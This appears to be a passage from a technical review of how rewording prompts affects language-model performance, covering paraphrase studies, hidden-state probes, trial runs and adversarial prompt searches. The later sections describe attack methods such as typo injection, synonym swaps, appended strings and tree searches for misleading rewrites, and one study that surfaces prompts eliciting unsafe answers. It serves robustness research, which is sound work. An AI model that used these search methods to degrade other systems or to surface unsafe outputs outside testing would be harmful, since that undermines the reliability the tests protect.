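Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, tested whether some kinds of rewording reliably help or hurt. They used 26 types of paraphrase in six families, including changes to word forms (morphology), vocabulary, sentence structure and the organisation of the text. They trained a version of GPT-3.5 to apply each type to the instructions of 120 tasks. Five open models then attempted 200 examples of each task. The examples stayed the same, so the study compares templates.

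The effects were typically small, with a median gain of 1.16% and a median loss of 0.87%, and no type of paraphrase helped consistently across tasks. Larger effects depended on the model. On summarization tasks, changing word forms (morphology) raised the performance of Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from Cohere, by 23.6%, but lowered that of Llama 3 8B by 16.4% and Gemma 7B by 16.1%. Chance probably inflated the exact sizes, since the sample has only five summarization tasks and these are some of the biggest effects among many combinations of model, task and paraphrase type. Even so, a rule like "avoid changing word forms" would help Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B but hurt Command R+ on these tasks.

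Wahle and colleagues also tested the familiarity hypothesis without using perplexity, by searching FineWeb, a public collection of web text with 350 billion tokens, for the passage closest to each original prompt and each paraphrase. Paraphrases that did better were not generally closer to a passage in the collection. FineWeb is only a substitute for the models' training data, but the result agrees with the weak link that Leidinger and colleagues found. Changes in length, word order and vocabulary also had correlations with performance close to zero.

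Some of the rewordings don't count as paraphrases by RobustAlpacaEval's standard. One helpful change to word forms produced the ungrammatical "one should must detect the sentiment of the sentence". Another helpful rewrite replaced a question about how people feel with one that lists the possible answers as positive, negative or neutral. The new question gives the model information that the original didn't, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of wording.

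### Grammar as a predictor

The strongest positive result for prediction from text alone comes from one narrow task. In *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had five open models sort 625 software requirements into functional ones, which state what a system should do, and non-functional ones, which cover qualities such as speed or security. The prompt defined each class. The researchers had Qwen3-32B reword 100 pairs of definitions to shift 30 linguistic measures, which produced 9,000 variants, and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

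An automatic tool then measured 124 features of every variant, including word length, parts of speech and the depth of the grammatical structure. Regression models trained on these features explained 38% to 42% of the variation in the four performance scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is enough to pick the better of two random templates about 72% of the time. Conjunctions, compound nouns, and word and sentence length were among the most useful predictors across models, while variety of vocabulary didn't matter. Many of the patterns that lowered performance also make text harder for people to read.

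This is much better than any result from the tests within cases, but it could be inflated for two reasons. Each original pair of definitions has 90 variants, so a regression trained on some and tested on others could earn part of its score by recognising the definition. The figure is convincing only if all the variants of a pair were in the training set or all were in the test set. Also, a definition with a missing clause or a vague term would do worse because of its content, even if the features capture this only as a difference in grammar.

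The result applies to templates on one task. Motger and colleagues averaged each variant's performance over 625 requirements, which removes most of the noise and all of the differences between requirements. A developer with a fixed classification task could use such a predictor to shorten a long list of candidate templates, after running thousands of tests to train it. It can't predict whether a different definition would improve the result for a single requirement.

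### Technical terms and explicit instructions

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is closer in design to RobustAlpacaEval because it reworded whole requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions for writing, coding, maths and other work. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. Only two of the ten variants are ordinary paraphrases. The others add irrelevant background, change the style, make the request vaguer or introduce typos.

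The paper calculates the average and standard deviation of each instruction's eleven scores. Instructions with higher averages had lower standard deviations, and a linear fit between the two had an R² of 0.70. The paper calls this a scaling law and takes it to mean that good prompts are also robust.

Much of this relationship is arithmetic. If all eleven versions score 90, the average is 90 and the spread is zero. If one drops to 40, the average falls to 85.5 and the standard deviation rises to 14.4. Because one failure causes both changes, a lower average nearly always comes with a larger spread among instructions that usually go well. Each point is also a different instruction, so the pattern shows that some requests are easier and steadier than others, but not that a better phrasing of the same request is steadier.

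The same problem affects the paper's advice on wording. Xie and colleagues found that technical terms like "algorithm" and explicit directives like "compare and contrast" were unusually common in the 3,247 instructions with high averages and low spread. But "algorithm" appears in programming requests, and Qwen-plus may simply be good at programming. The word counts come from instructions for different tasks, so they can't separate a word's effect from the task's.

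A follow-up experiment tests the advice more directly. An automatic agent rewrote prompts to include technical terms and explicit directives, and the researchers compared the results on 2,000 samples in each of six fields. The judge's scores for three of them were:

| Field | Average before | Average after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code writing | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
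| Health and medicine | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |

The spread fell in all six fields, and the average rose in four. If the standard deviations are across eleven phrasings and the scores are normally distributed, the expected worst score would rise from about 57 to 71 for code and from 70 to 75 for medicine. For creative writing it would rise only from 64 to 66, while the average fell by six points.

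The agent's rewrites add requirements that the user never stated. In the paper's example, a request for a Python function that sorts a list becomes a request that specifies the QuickSort algorithm. Answers to the new prompt vary less because it permits fewer of them, but most people who want a sorted list would be better off with Python's built-in function.

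## Predicting failures from hidden states, self-assessment and trial runs

Perplexity gives one number per phrasing, while a model's hidden states contain thousands of numbers per token, some of which might differ between phrasings that lead to good and bad answers. Cao and colleagues looked for such differences and also asked models which of two phrasings they would answer better.

### Hidden states of good and bad phrasings

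They began with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. For Llama-2-7B-chat, they plotted the hidden state of every phrasing along the top two directions and shaded each point by the phrasing's rank among the eleven in its case. The plot showed no separation between good and bad phrasings.

The plot is a weak test because its strongest directions are likely to reflect topic. A request about spam and a request for an exercise plan probably differ far more than two wordings of either. Hidden states can also contain information that doesn't dominate such a plot. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a small model would refuse or give a wrong answer. The probe's direction lay partly outside the plane of the two strongest components.

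Cao and colleagues then trained a probe, a small neural network with three layers that turns a hidden state into a single score r. Training raises the average, over pairs of phrasings of the same case, of

log σ( r(better phrasing) − r(worse phrasing) ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If both phrasings get the same score, σ is 0.5. If the better one scores 2 points higher, σ is 0.88. Only the difference within a pair counts, so the probe gains nothing by recognising that a request is hard.

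They split the data in two ways, each time using three parts for training and one for testing. The first split divided the phrasings within each case, so the probe had been trained on other wordings of every test request. The second divided the cases, so the test requests were new, as a real user's would be. Accuracy was close to 50% with both splits.

Because the test is small, the experiment is good evidence against a probe with 60% accuracy but weak evidence against one with 53%. With about 100 cases, the split between cases leaves roughly 25 for testing. Each has 55 pairs of phrasings, but pairs that share a phrasing are not independent, and a predictor that only guesses would typically score about 2 points above or below 50%. The split within cases leaves about three phrasings per case for testing, which raises the typical error to about 3 points.

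The scores used for training are probably noisy too, which makes a probe harder to train and limits its measured accuracy. The paper shows the probe's results for only one model and doesn't say which layer or token the hidden states came from, a choice that can determine whether a probe works. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, found that probes on early layers did poorly. On one test, probes on the first quarter of a question's tokens were close to random, and performance improved sharply towards the last tokens.

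### Asking the model to choose

Cao and colleagues tested self-assessment by showing a model two phrasings and asking which would let it give the more helpful, accurate and comprehensive response. They presented each pair in both orders. The table shows how often the model chose the phrasing that had produced its better answer.

| Model | Best against worst phrasing | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 58.9% | 53.0% |
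| ChatGPT | 51.0% | 50.2% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 50.6% | 49.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 49.7% | 50.1% |

Three of the four models are indistinguishable from guessing. They may be unable to judge the phrasings, or they may favor one position. A model that always picks the first phrasing scores exactly 50% when every pair appears in both orders. Showing both orders keeps this bias from inflating the score, but the bias can still hide a weak ability to judge the phrasings.

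Llama-2-70B-chat may have had some ability to tell the best phrasing from the worst. It scored 58.9% on about 100 best-worst pairs, which is around two standard errors above chance. The standard error is 3.5 to 5 points, depending on how much the answers in the two orders agree. It was the largest of the open-weight models, and its score on all pairs was also the highest. Even so, a user who followed its advice would have chosen the worst phrasing over the best about 41% of the time.

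### Hard tasks and unlucky runs

Other studies report much higher scores for predicting failure, but many of them compare different questions or tasks, which is an easier problem. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Like pairwise accuracy, it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate the difference with two programming tasks. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, tried each task ten times and solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores what happens in a run could give every run of the easy task a failure risk of 0.1 and every run of the hard task a failure risk of 0.9.

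There are ten failures and ten successes, so 100 pairs to compare:

- In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard task and the success on the easy one, and the predictor is right.
- In 18 pairs, both runs are on the same task and the scores tie, which counts as half right.
- In one pair, the failure is on the easy task and the success on the hard one, and the predictor is wrong.

The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90. Within either task it is 0.50, because all ten runs get the same score.

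Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues counted the pairs of runs behind a pooled AUROC in three public collections of agent runs, and found that more than 99.93% compared different combinations of model and task. A predictor given only each combination's difficulty reached up to 0.945 on the pooled data, at the top of the 0.85 to 0.94 range that published methods often report. When they instead compared successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model, methods that monitor a run in its early stages scored only 0.50 to 0.55. Probes on hidden states were also weak at that stage. Prediction improved later in the run and was better for weaker agents. In their simulations with a fixed budget, stopping runs early when they were predicted to fail helped only once the AUROC within a task reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

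The same problem arises with phrasings. RobustAlpacaEval's roughly 1,100 prompts form around 604,000 pairs, but only 5,500 of those pairs compare two phrasings of the same request. About 99% of a pooled score would therefore reflect which requests are hard. The PromptSET scores have the same weakness. Cao and colleagues compared only phrasings of the same request, so their 50% isn't comparable to a pooled 0.90.

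A predictor of hard cases is still useful for choosing which requests to send to a stronger model or a human, but it doesn't help a user decide whether to reword a request.

The weak early scores for agents don't show whether bad phrasings can be predicted. Two runs of one task start from the same prompt, so nothing distinguishes them at the outset, whereas two phrasings produce different hidden states from the start.

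### What later probes predict

Ashok and May gave Llama 3.1 8B classification questions and prompted it to explain its reasoning before answering. They trained linear probes on the hidden state of the last input token, before the model had written anything, to predict its eventual answer. The probe made a prediction only when its confidence passed a threshold, set on separate data so that about 90% of the predictions above it were correct. Otherwise the model reasoned as usual. On 27 datasets, this reduced computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

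The probes could also predict some refusals and failures to follow a required format. They could not predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong, which Ashok and May attribute to the need for knowledge the model lacks. A model's answer is much easier to predict than its mistakes, because the model's computation produces the answer, but whether that answer is wrong also depends on facts outside the model. The reduction in computation was measured against running the model in full, which doesn't show whether a classifier reading only the words of the prompt would have done as well.

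Kazei directly compared probes of hidden states with baselines that used only features of the question. He asked small models 784 factual questions, took the hidden state just before the first word of the answer, and scored each probe against the best of four such baselines. The features included the question's words, its subject area and, in the most generous baseline, how hard its writer expected it to be.

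On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted correct answers only 2.4 points more accurately than the best baseline, which is within the variation between test folds. Its advantage was larger for distinguishing refusals from wrong answers, at 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. The Qwen probe's AUROC on this task was 0.944, but the question alone could predict much of the outcome. Every refusal came on a question about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all such questions named a year.

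Llama 3.2 3B is an exception. On two other sets of factual questions, its probe beat the best baseline by 21 to 25 points when predicting correctness, so hidden states can contain much more information about a coming mistake than the question's surface features do. This may not conflict with the failure on multiple-choice questions, because hidden states may show early that a model has no stored fact about an obscure person but not that it will choose badly among four plausible options. Every comparison is between different questions, however, so even Llama's probe predicts only which questions the model can answer.

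*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) also compared answers to the same question, using Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same layers four times. A probe on the hidden states of the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the final answer to a logic puzzle would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in those tokens. Both figures cover only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion.

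Most of that advantage disappeared on a second set of 1,164 questions, where the baseline included features such as the length of the proof required. The baseline scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain just included zero.

Kirin then paired a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, so that differences in question difficulty could not affect the comparison. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A language model fine-tuned to read the same text did nearly as well, at 72%, so much of the signal was in the text itself. The probe did well mainly when the incorrect answer went on to state its conclusion earlier than the correct one, which suggests that the probe detected hasty reasoning. On grade-school maths questions and on a related model, the within-question results were too uncertain to distinguish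 from chance.

| Comparison | What stays the same | Predictor's score | Score of a simpler baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin, answers to different logic puzzles | The kind of task | 0.683 | 0.681, from token confidence and question features |
| Kirin, two answers to one puzzle | The question and its wording | 0.740 | 0.719, from a model reading the text |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, two runs of one agent task, early on | The task and the agent | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.50, from the task's difficulty |
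| Cao and colleagues, two phrasings of one request | The request | About 0.50 | 0.50, from guessing |

Only the last row tests whether hidden states reveal which wording of a request is worse. Kirin's two answers come from the same prompt and differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A probe that detects a bad answer 48 tokens in could trigger a restart, but it can't show whether the prompt caused the problem. In the same experiments, the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted little beyond difficulty, which is mildly discouraging for detecting a bad phrasing before the model starts to answer.

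### Confidence and instability

A model's confidence in its answer may show how easily rewording can change it. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, tested eight models with twelve prompt styles per question, using greedy decoding. Their measure, PromptSensiScore, takes every pair of phrasings of a case, averages the absolute difference between the two scores, and then averages over cases:

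S = Σ |Y(p_i) − Y(p_j)| / (number of pairs), PSS = average of S over cases.

Here Y(p) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If k of the twelve phrasings succeed, S is k(12 − k)/66. S is 0 when all twelve succeed or all fail, 0.17 when eleven succeed, and 0.55, its maximum, when six succeed.

In one study, models were less sensitive to wording when they assigned a higher probability to the correct answer. This is expected, because a rewording has to shift the log-odds further to change an answer the model strongly favors. Suppose a rewording shifts the log-odds between two answers by 1. If the model gave them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the log-odds were 0.04, so the shift can reverse the choice. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05, the log-odds were 2.94, so the choice stays the same.

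This confidence is the probability of the correct answer, so a user who doesn't know that answer can't compute it. The user can instead measure the probability of the model's preferred answer, but a model can be confidently and consistently wrong. In Kazei's tests of Qwen3-1.7B, tokens had an average probability of about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in incorrect ones, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. Low confidence is a reasonable sign that an answer may change if someone rewords the request, but it doesn't identify which wording will fail.

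### A bound on the effect of rewording

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use calculus to ask how far a rewording can change the probability of a model's next token. They treat the log probability of a token y, normally the correct answer, as a smooth function of the hidden state h. If two phrasings produce the hidden states h₀ and h₁, the first term of a Taylor expansion gives

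log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀).

The gradient ∇ shows how quickly the log probability changes as the hidden state moves in each direction. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

Rewording a prompt has little effect on the model's output if the output responds little to changes in the hidden state, or if the two phrasings produce nearly the same state.

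In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier they trained pulled pictures of the same kind together through most of its layers. The two results are hard to compare because they rescaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1. This limits any distance to 2, so the figure of 70 must come from vectors that were not rescaled. Hidden states often grow longer with depth, which would increase the distance between two phrasings even if the angle between them stayed the same.

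As a forecast for a particular phrasing, the bound has three weaknesses:

- It has no sign. If the gradient's length were 0.1 and the distance 70, the bound would be 7, which allows the probability of the correct answer to rise or fall by a factor of about 1,100.
- It can be very loose. The actual change equals the bound times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the change in hidden state. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of around 0.02, which would turn a change of 7 into one of 0.13.
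- It is only approximate. The expansion is accurate for small changes, and a distance of 70 may not be small. A strict bound would need the largest gradient anywhere between the two states. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors.

Keeping the sign of the original product would let us predict which phrasing is better, but calculating the product for the correct answer requires knowing that answer.

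The bound is more useful for comparing kinds of rewording, because the distance can be measured without an answer key. On open-ended requests, typos moved the hidden state furthest, followed by spacing and punctuation errors, then by replacing one to three words with synonyms. This fits Brittlebench, where word-level changes such as typos usually hurt performance more than paraphrases did. Within a model family, a higher average bound also went with a higher PromptSensiScore. The evidence covers eleven small models in four families, so the trend within each family rests on only two or three models.

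### Trial runs

Running a phrasing and scoring the answer avoids forecasting, but a few runs can miss a rare failure. A phrasing that fails 2% of the time has about a 90% chance of passing five runs and a 5% chance of passing 150.

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tried to predict which prompts would fail in later runs after passing five. They used 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, and counted an answer as a failure if an automatic judge found it unsafe. Qwen 2.5 7B gave no unsafe answers to 4,923 of the prompts in five runs, but 790 of those prompts failed at least once in a separate test of 150 runs each. The overall rate of unsafe answers was nearly the same in the two tests, at 7.50% and 7.54%, so five runs per prompt measured the average well but missed half of the prompts that could fail.

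A model trained on the five-run results ranked the prompts that had passed by their predicted risk of failure, using features of the text and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. In the riskiest tenth, 40.8% of prompts later failed, compared with 16.0% overall. Testing only that tenth would have found 25.4% of the hidden failures in Qwen and 18.7% in Gemma 3n E4B, compared with 10% for a random tenth. Choosing the prompts most similar to known failures did almost as well for Qwen.

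The prompts fall into 314 groups of about 18, each with a common intent, and the training data excluded the group under test, so the ranking cannot rely on earlier examples of the same request. But the ranking covers all the groups together, so much of the gain could come from identifying risky subjects. The embedding is also poorly suited to finding the worst of several paraphrases, because texts with the same meaning get nearly the same embedding. Within a single case, a safer way to use the idea is to test every phrasing briefly, then do more runs of those that look weakest.

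Trial runs can also give an estimate of a success rate when there are very few of them, provided that the estimate takes account of how prompts usually perform. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*, treat each test as a toss of a coin that lands on "correct" with unknown probability θ. After a successes and b failures, Bayes' rule gives

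P(θ | results) ∝ P(θ) × θ^a × (1 − θ)^b.

P(θ) is the prior, the spread of success rates expected before any test. The estimate comes from 700 pieces of code and 700 prompts that a language model wrote for 70 tasks, each run on about 100 examples. Most of the code was either always right or always wrong, while the prompts had many success rates in between.

This is why a developer learns much more from three passes when testing code than when testing a prompt. If 45% of programs always work, 45% never work and the rest have success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, a program that passes three times has about a 95% chance of always working. If a prompt's success rate could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, there is still a 66% chance after three passes that its true rate is below 90%.

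Zheng and colleagues build a more specific prior by searching a collection of earlier tests for similar tasks, and for prompts that succeeded and failed on the same examples as the new prompt. Each of these prompts contributes a curve of plausible success rates. The method gives less weight to curves that conflict with the new prompt's own results, and caps each curve's influence at the equivalent of 40 test results, so that enough testing of the new prompt outweighs the prior. They report that this works better than using either no earlier tests or the whole collection.

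Their target is the average success of a prompt, such as a template, over a task, but the same formula can apply to repeated runs of one phrasing. The other phrasings of the case would then supply the prior. If they suggest a success rate of around 70%, with a weight equal to ten earlier runs, a phrasing that fails all three of its runs would get an estimate of 7/13, or 54%, instead of zero. This makes it less likely that an unlucky phrasing is mistaken for a bad one, but it also makes a truly bad phrasing look better than it is until it has failed many more times.

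## Adversarial search compared with ordinary paraphrases

Testing a fixed list of paraphrases measures a model's performance only on those wordings. An adversarial search uses each score to decide which wording to try next, and keeps the wordings that lower the score most. Researchers call this an adversarial attack even when the aim is to measure a model's worst performance on ordinary tasks, not to get around its safety training. Searches can find failures that a fixed list misses, but some of the wordings they find are ones nobody would type, and others change the task.

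### How a search works

*JevAdvBench* (2026) tests a decision model called Jev with a typical loop:

1. A language model reads the question, the correct answer and a record of earlier attempts, and proposes 24 edits.
2. Jev answers each edited version once.
3. The program ranks the versions, with wrong answers above right ones, and then by loss, a number that rises as the answer gets worse. It keeps the worst-scoring version so far.
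4. The loop repeats until the answer is wrong by a set margin or the budget runs out.

Other searches use a simple rule instead of a language model. They delete words one at a time to see which ones affect the score most, then swap those words for synonyms.

Adversarial search takes many queries. Eleven of the methods in *JevAdvBench* needed 381,284 in total, and a character-by-character search alone needed 633,022. Run-to-run noise also distorts the result, as it does any minimum. *JevAdvBench* partly addresses this by asking each original question twice and excluding from the success rate any that Jev gets wrong either time.

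*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker by reinforcement learning on the target model's own responses. On natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the attacker cut accuracy to 2% within 20 queries. Random errors alone could produce the same figure, because a model that answered each version correctly 82% of the time, whatever the wording, would get through 20 tries without a mistake in only 2% of cases. Chance is probably not the whole explanation, since on generative models the trained attacker consistently did more damage than an untrained one.

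### PromptRobust

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, ran one of the first large studies of this kind. They attacked templates instead of single cases, looking for one change δ to an instruction P that does the most damage over a whole dataset:

max over allowed δ of Σ L( f([P + δ, x]), y ).

Here x is the data for one case, y the correct answer, f the model and L the loss. The result is a version of worst-template performance in which the template is found by search. Each search took about 100 passes through the dataset on average.

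They used seven existing attack methods at four levels:

- Character: TextBugger and DeepWordBug introduce typos.
- Word: TextFooler and BertAttack swap words for synonyms or for words that fit the context.
- Sentence: StressTest adds phrases such as "and true is true" to the end, and CheckList adds a random string of ten letters and digits.
- Semantic: GPT-4 writes the prompt in six other languages, and Google's translator turns it back into English.

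The tests cover thirteen datasets across eight tasks, including sentiment, grammar, reading comprehension, translation and maths. The measure is the relative drop in performance, so a fall from 90% to 60% counts as a 33% drop. The table gives the average relative drop caused by one method from each level.

| Model | Typos (TextBugger) | Word swaps (BertAttack) | Random string (CheckList) | Translated rewordings |
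|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 81 | 84 | 64 | 74 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 67 | 74 | 34 | 66 |
| ChatGPT | 14 | 34 | 7 | 26 |
| Flan-T5-large | 9 | 21 | 4 | 10 |
| Flan-UL2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 27 | −2 | 3 |
| All models | 21 | 33 | 12 | 22 |

Word swaps reduce every model's performance the most. The paper's introduction gives the average drop as 39%, but its results section gives 33%, which matches the table.

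Relative drops make weak models look worse than they are. Vicuna averaged only 21% on a two-way sentiment test before any attack, less than half the score expected from random guessing, so it was evidently often failing to give either label. Losing most of that 21% is weak evidence about its sensitivity to wording.

The GPT-4 row shows results on adversarial prompts that Zhu and colleagues had found for ChatGPT, because attacking GPT-4 directly would have cost too much. Such prompts transfer poorly between models. The BertAttack prompts that hurt ChatGPT most reduced Flan-T5-large's performance by only 5% and Flan-UL2's by 8%. GPT-4 may therefore look robust partly because they didn't search for prompts that exploit its own weaknesses, as they acknowledge.

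The translated rewordings are closer to ordinary paraphrases than to a search, yet they lowered ChatGPT's performance by 26%, compared with 34% for the best word-level search. For the two Flan models, the search lowered performance by at least roughly twice as much as the rewordings did. Part of every drop comes from the choice of starting prompts, because Zhu and colleagues attacked the three best of ten prompts of each type, and almost any replacement for one of those will look a little worse. For ChatGPT, this probably explains only a few points of the drop.

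### A synonym that changes the request

Word swaps are also the changes most likely to alter the meaning. One original template casts the model as a mathematics instructor and tells it to "calculate the answer to the following problem". TextFooler changed "answer" to "address", which is nonsense. BertAttack changed it to "sum", which is more deceptive because it reads well.

Suppose a new template asks for the sum, and the problem is "What is 6 times 7?" The answer is 42, but the sum of the two numbers is 13, so the benchmark marks a model wrong for replying 13 even though it did what the prompt asked. A checker who looked only at an addition problem, such as "What is 6 plus 7?", would approve the template because the answer and the sum are the same. Other readers might accept it because people sometimes call any arithmetic problem a sum.

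If four in five problems are not additions, and the model takes the word literally in a quarter of those, it loses a fifth of its score for following the prompt as written. BertAttack's average drop on the maths problems was 42%. Changed meanings could account for a good part of that drop, but the figures don't show how much.

Both tools automatically compare the embeddings of the old and new text and reject a change if the similarity falls below a threshold. Zhu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.84 for TextFooler and 0.8 for BertAttack, but "address" and "sum" still passed.

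Zhu and colleagues also asked five volunteers to compare 100 attacked prompts with the originals, and on average they accepted more than 85% of the attacked prompts. Their standard was generous, since they accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with" as a version of "Resolve the following mathematical question associated with".

Removing the unacceptable prompts lowered the word-level drops only slightly, from 31% to 29% for TextFooler and from 33% to 31% for BertAttack. This is weak evidence that the drops don't depend on unacceptable prompts, since the volunteers saw only 100 of 4,788 prompts and it's unclear how the researchers identified the rest. The figures for added sentences also changed, from 12% to 16% for CheckList, even though the volunteers never rated those prompts, so something other than the exclusions must differ between the two sets of results.

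GPT-4 also answered sentiment questions from AdvGLUE, a dataset of adversarial inputs. It scored 63.5% with the original prompts and 0% with BertAttack's. Random guessing on a two-way test would score about 50%, so the zero suggests that GPT-4 stopped replying with the expected labels or swapped them, which garbled instructions would cause.

### Typos, padding and stacked changes

Romanou and colleagues made their changes without any feedback from the model, so the changes are not a search, although picking the most damaging kind afterwards is a little like one. The table shows by how many points four kinds of change reduced accuracy on the six multiple-choice tests in Brittlebench, with no solved examples in the prompt.

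| Model | Typos | Missing function words | Runs of extra spaces | Five quotation marks at each end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.3 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3 | 6.2 | 9.4 | 21.6 |

In the typo setting, the program gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, far above most people's error rate. When Romanou and colleagues varied the number of typos for two of the larger models, accuracy fell more or less steadily as typos increased. The drops in the table therefore overstate the loss for someone who mistypes one or two words.

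Quotation marks greatly lowered the accuracy of the two 8-billion-parameter models but barely lowered that of the commercial models. Padding with spaces raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 1.5 points. When the prompt included solved examples, quotation marks lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 33% to 11%, below the 20% to 25% expected from guessing on most of these tests. The model probably failed to return answers in the required form.

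The code test HumanEval shows the same sort of failure more clearly. Word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37% to 1% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 48% to 2%. The models had copied broken spelling, such as "numbe r" for "number", into their programs, and the programs wouldn't run. This is a real failure for a programmer who pastes in damaged text, but it doesn't show that the models misunderstood the task.

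Romanou and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with two changes applied together. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, much more than either change alone, and the order of the changes affected the result. The second change rarely undid the damage from the first.

The 45% is the worst result from up to 210 ordered pairs of fifteen kinds of change. It comes from one small model on one test, and that model was already unusually sensitive to quotation marks. The result is good evidence that damage can compound, but it is a poor estimate of what users experience, because few people would type a question that combined two such changes at these strengths. Software that assembles prompts from several pieces could plausibly leave stray characters at both ends, so developers have more reason to worry about padding than people typing their own prompts do.

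### Checking that the meaning survives

According to their appendix, the 99.8% preservation rate that Romanou and colleagues report covers only typos, missing function words, merged words and split words. Their main text suggests that it covers every kind of change. GPT-5 judged 100 instances of each of the four changes on each of the six tests, 2,400 in all, and found five failures. One kind of failure came from splitting "greater than", which can destroy the logic of a question.

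The human annotators seem to have been stricter. They labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 on 94% of it. The sample probably came from the same 2,400 instances, of which GPT-5 flagged almost none. If so, nearly all the disagreements must be instances where the humans saw a loss of information and GPT-5 did not, which would mean the humans flagged at least 5% of the sample. The annotators also agreed with one another only 89% of the time, which could not happen if they had all passed nearly everything.

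At a 5% rate, about 40% of cases with ten such changes would contain at least one defective version, assuming failures are independent, compared with 2% at the published rate. If one altered question in twenty were unanswerable, a strong model's Brittlebench average would also fall by up to four or five points for reasons unrelated to robustness, about as much as Claude Opus 4.5 loses to typos.

Cao and colleagues had reviewers check every paraphrase. This is better for a worst-case score than checking a sample, which only estimates the number of defects and leaves any defects outside the sample in the data. Reviewers can check about a thousand paraphrases this way, but not the hundreds of thousands of versions that a search can produce. The reviewers also had the harder judgement to make, because open-ended requests have no correct answer to compare.

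A sensible compromise for a search would be to check by hand only the final wording for each case. The search chose those wordings because they hurt the model's performance, so defective wordings are probably much more common among them than in a random sample.

### Searching for the worst natural paraphrase

The ideal study would search only among fluent wordings that keep the meaning. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) describes finding the worst such paraphrase as an open challenge and proposes working on the model's internal representations instead. It measured Llama-2-13B-chat on RobustAlpacaEval's paraphrases and found that the best reward from a scoring model could be twice the worst. On Cao and colleagues' win rates, the same model's best score is nearly eleven times its worst, so the size of a worst-case effect depends heavily on the scoring scale as well as the wordings.

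*Dive into Ambiguity* (2026) searches a tree of rewrites for a prompt that keeps the user's intent but makes the model state something false. Each branch substitutes a synonym, paraphrases the prompt or adds a modifier, and the search scores the candidates and continues from the best one. The modifiers are meant to distract the model, but they can also make a question ambiguous to a person. An answer that is wrong under one reasonable reading may then be right under another.

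*SelfPrompt* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used stricter filters and found much smaller effects. Models classified sentences such as "Alan Turing works in the field of logic" as true, naming the wrong thing or stating the wrong relationship. Each model then rewrote the sentences, keeping their meaning, to try to make itself answer wrongly. A filter discarded any rewrite that was too surprising (perplexity above about 74) or too far from the original (embedding similarity below about 0.90). These thresholds are calculated from the formulas in the paper.

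The accuracy of two Gemma 2 models fell by only 2.6 to 4.9 points on medical and biological facts. The larger model lost more. Pei and colleagues suggest that the smaller one was less affected because it understood less of the specialised text, but it may instead have written weaker attacks, since each model was tested on attacks it wrote itself. The method also does not use feedback from failed attempts, so the small drops are weak evidence that no damaging paraphrase exists.

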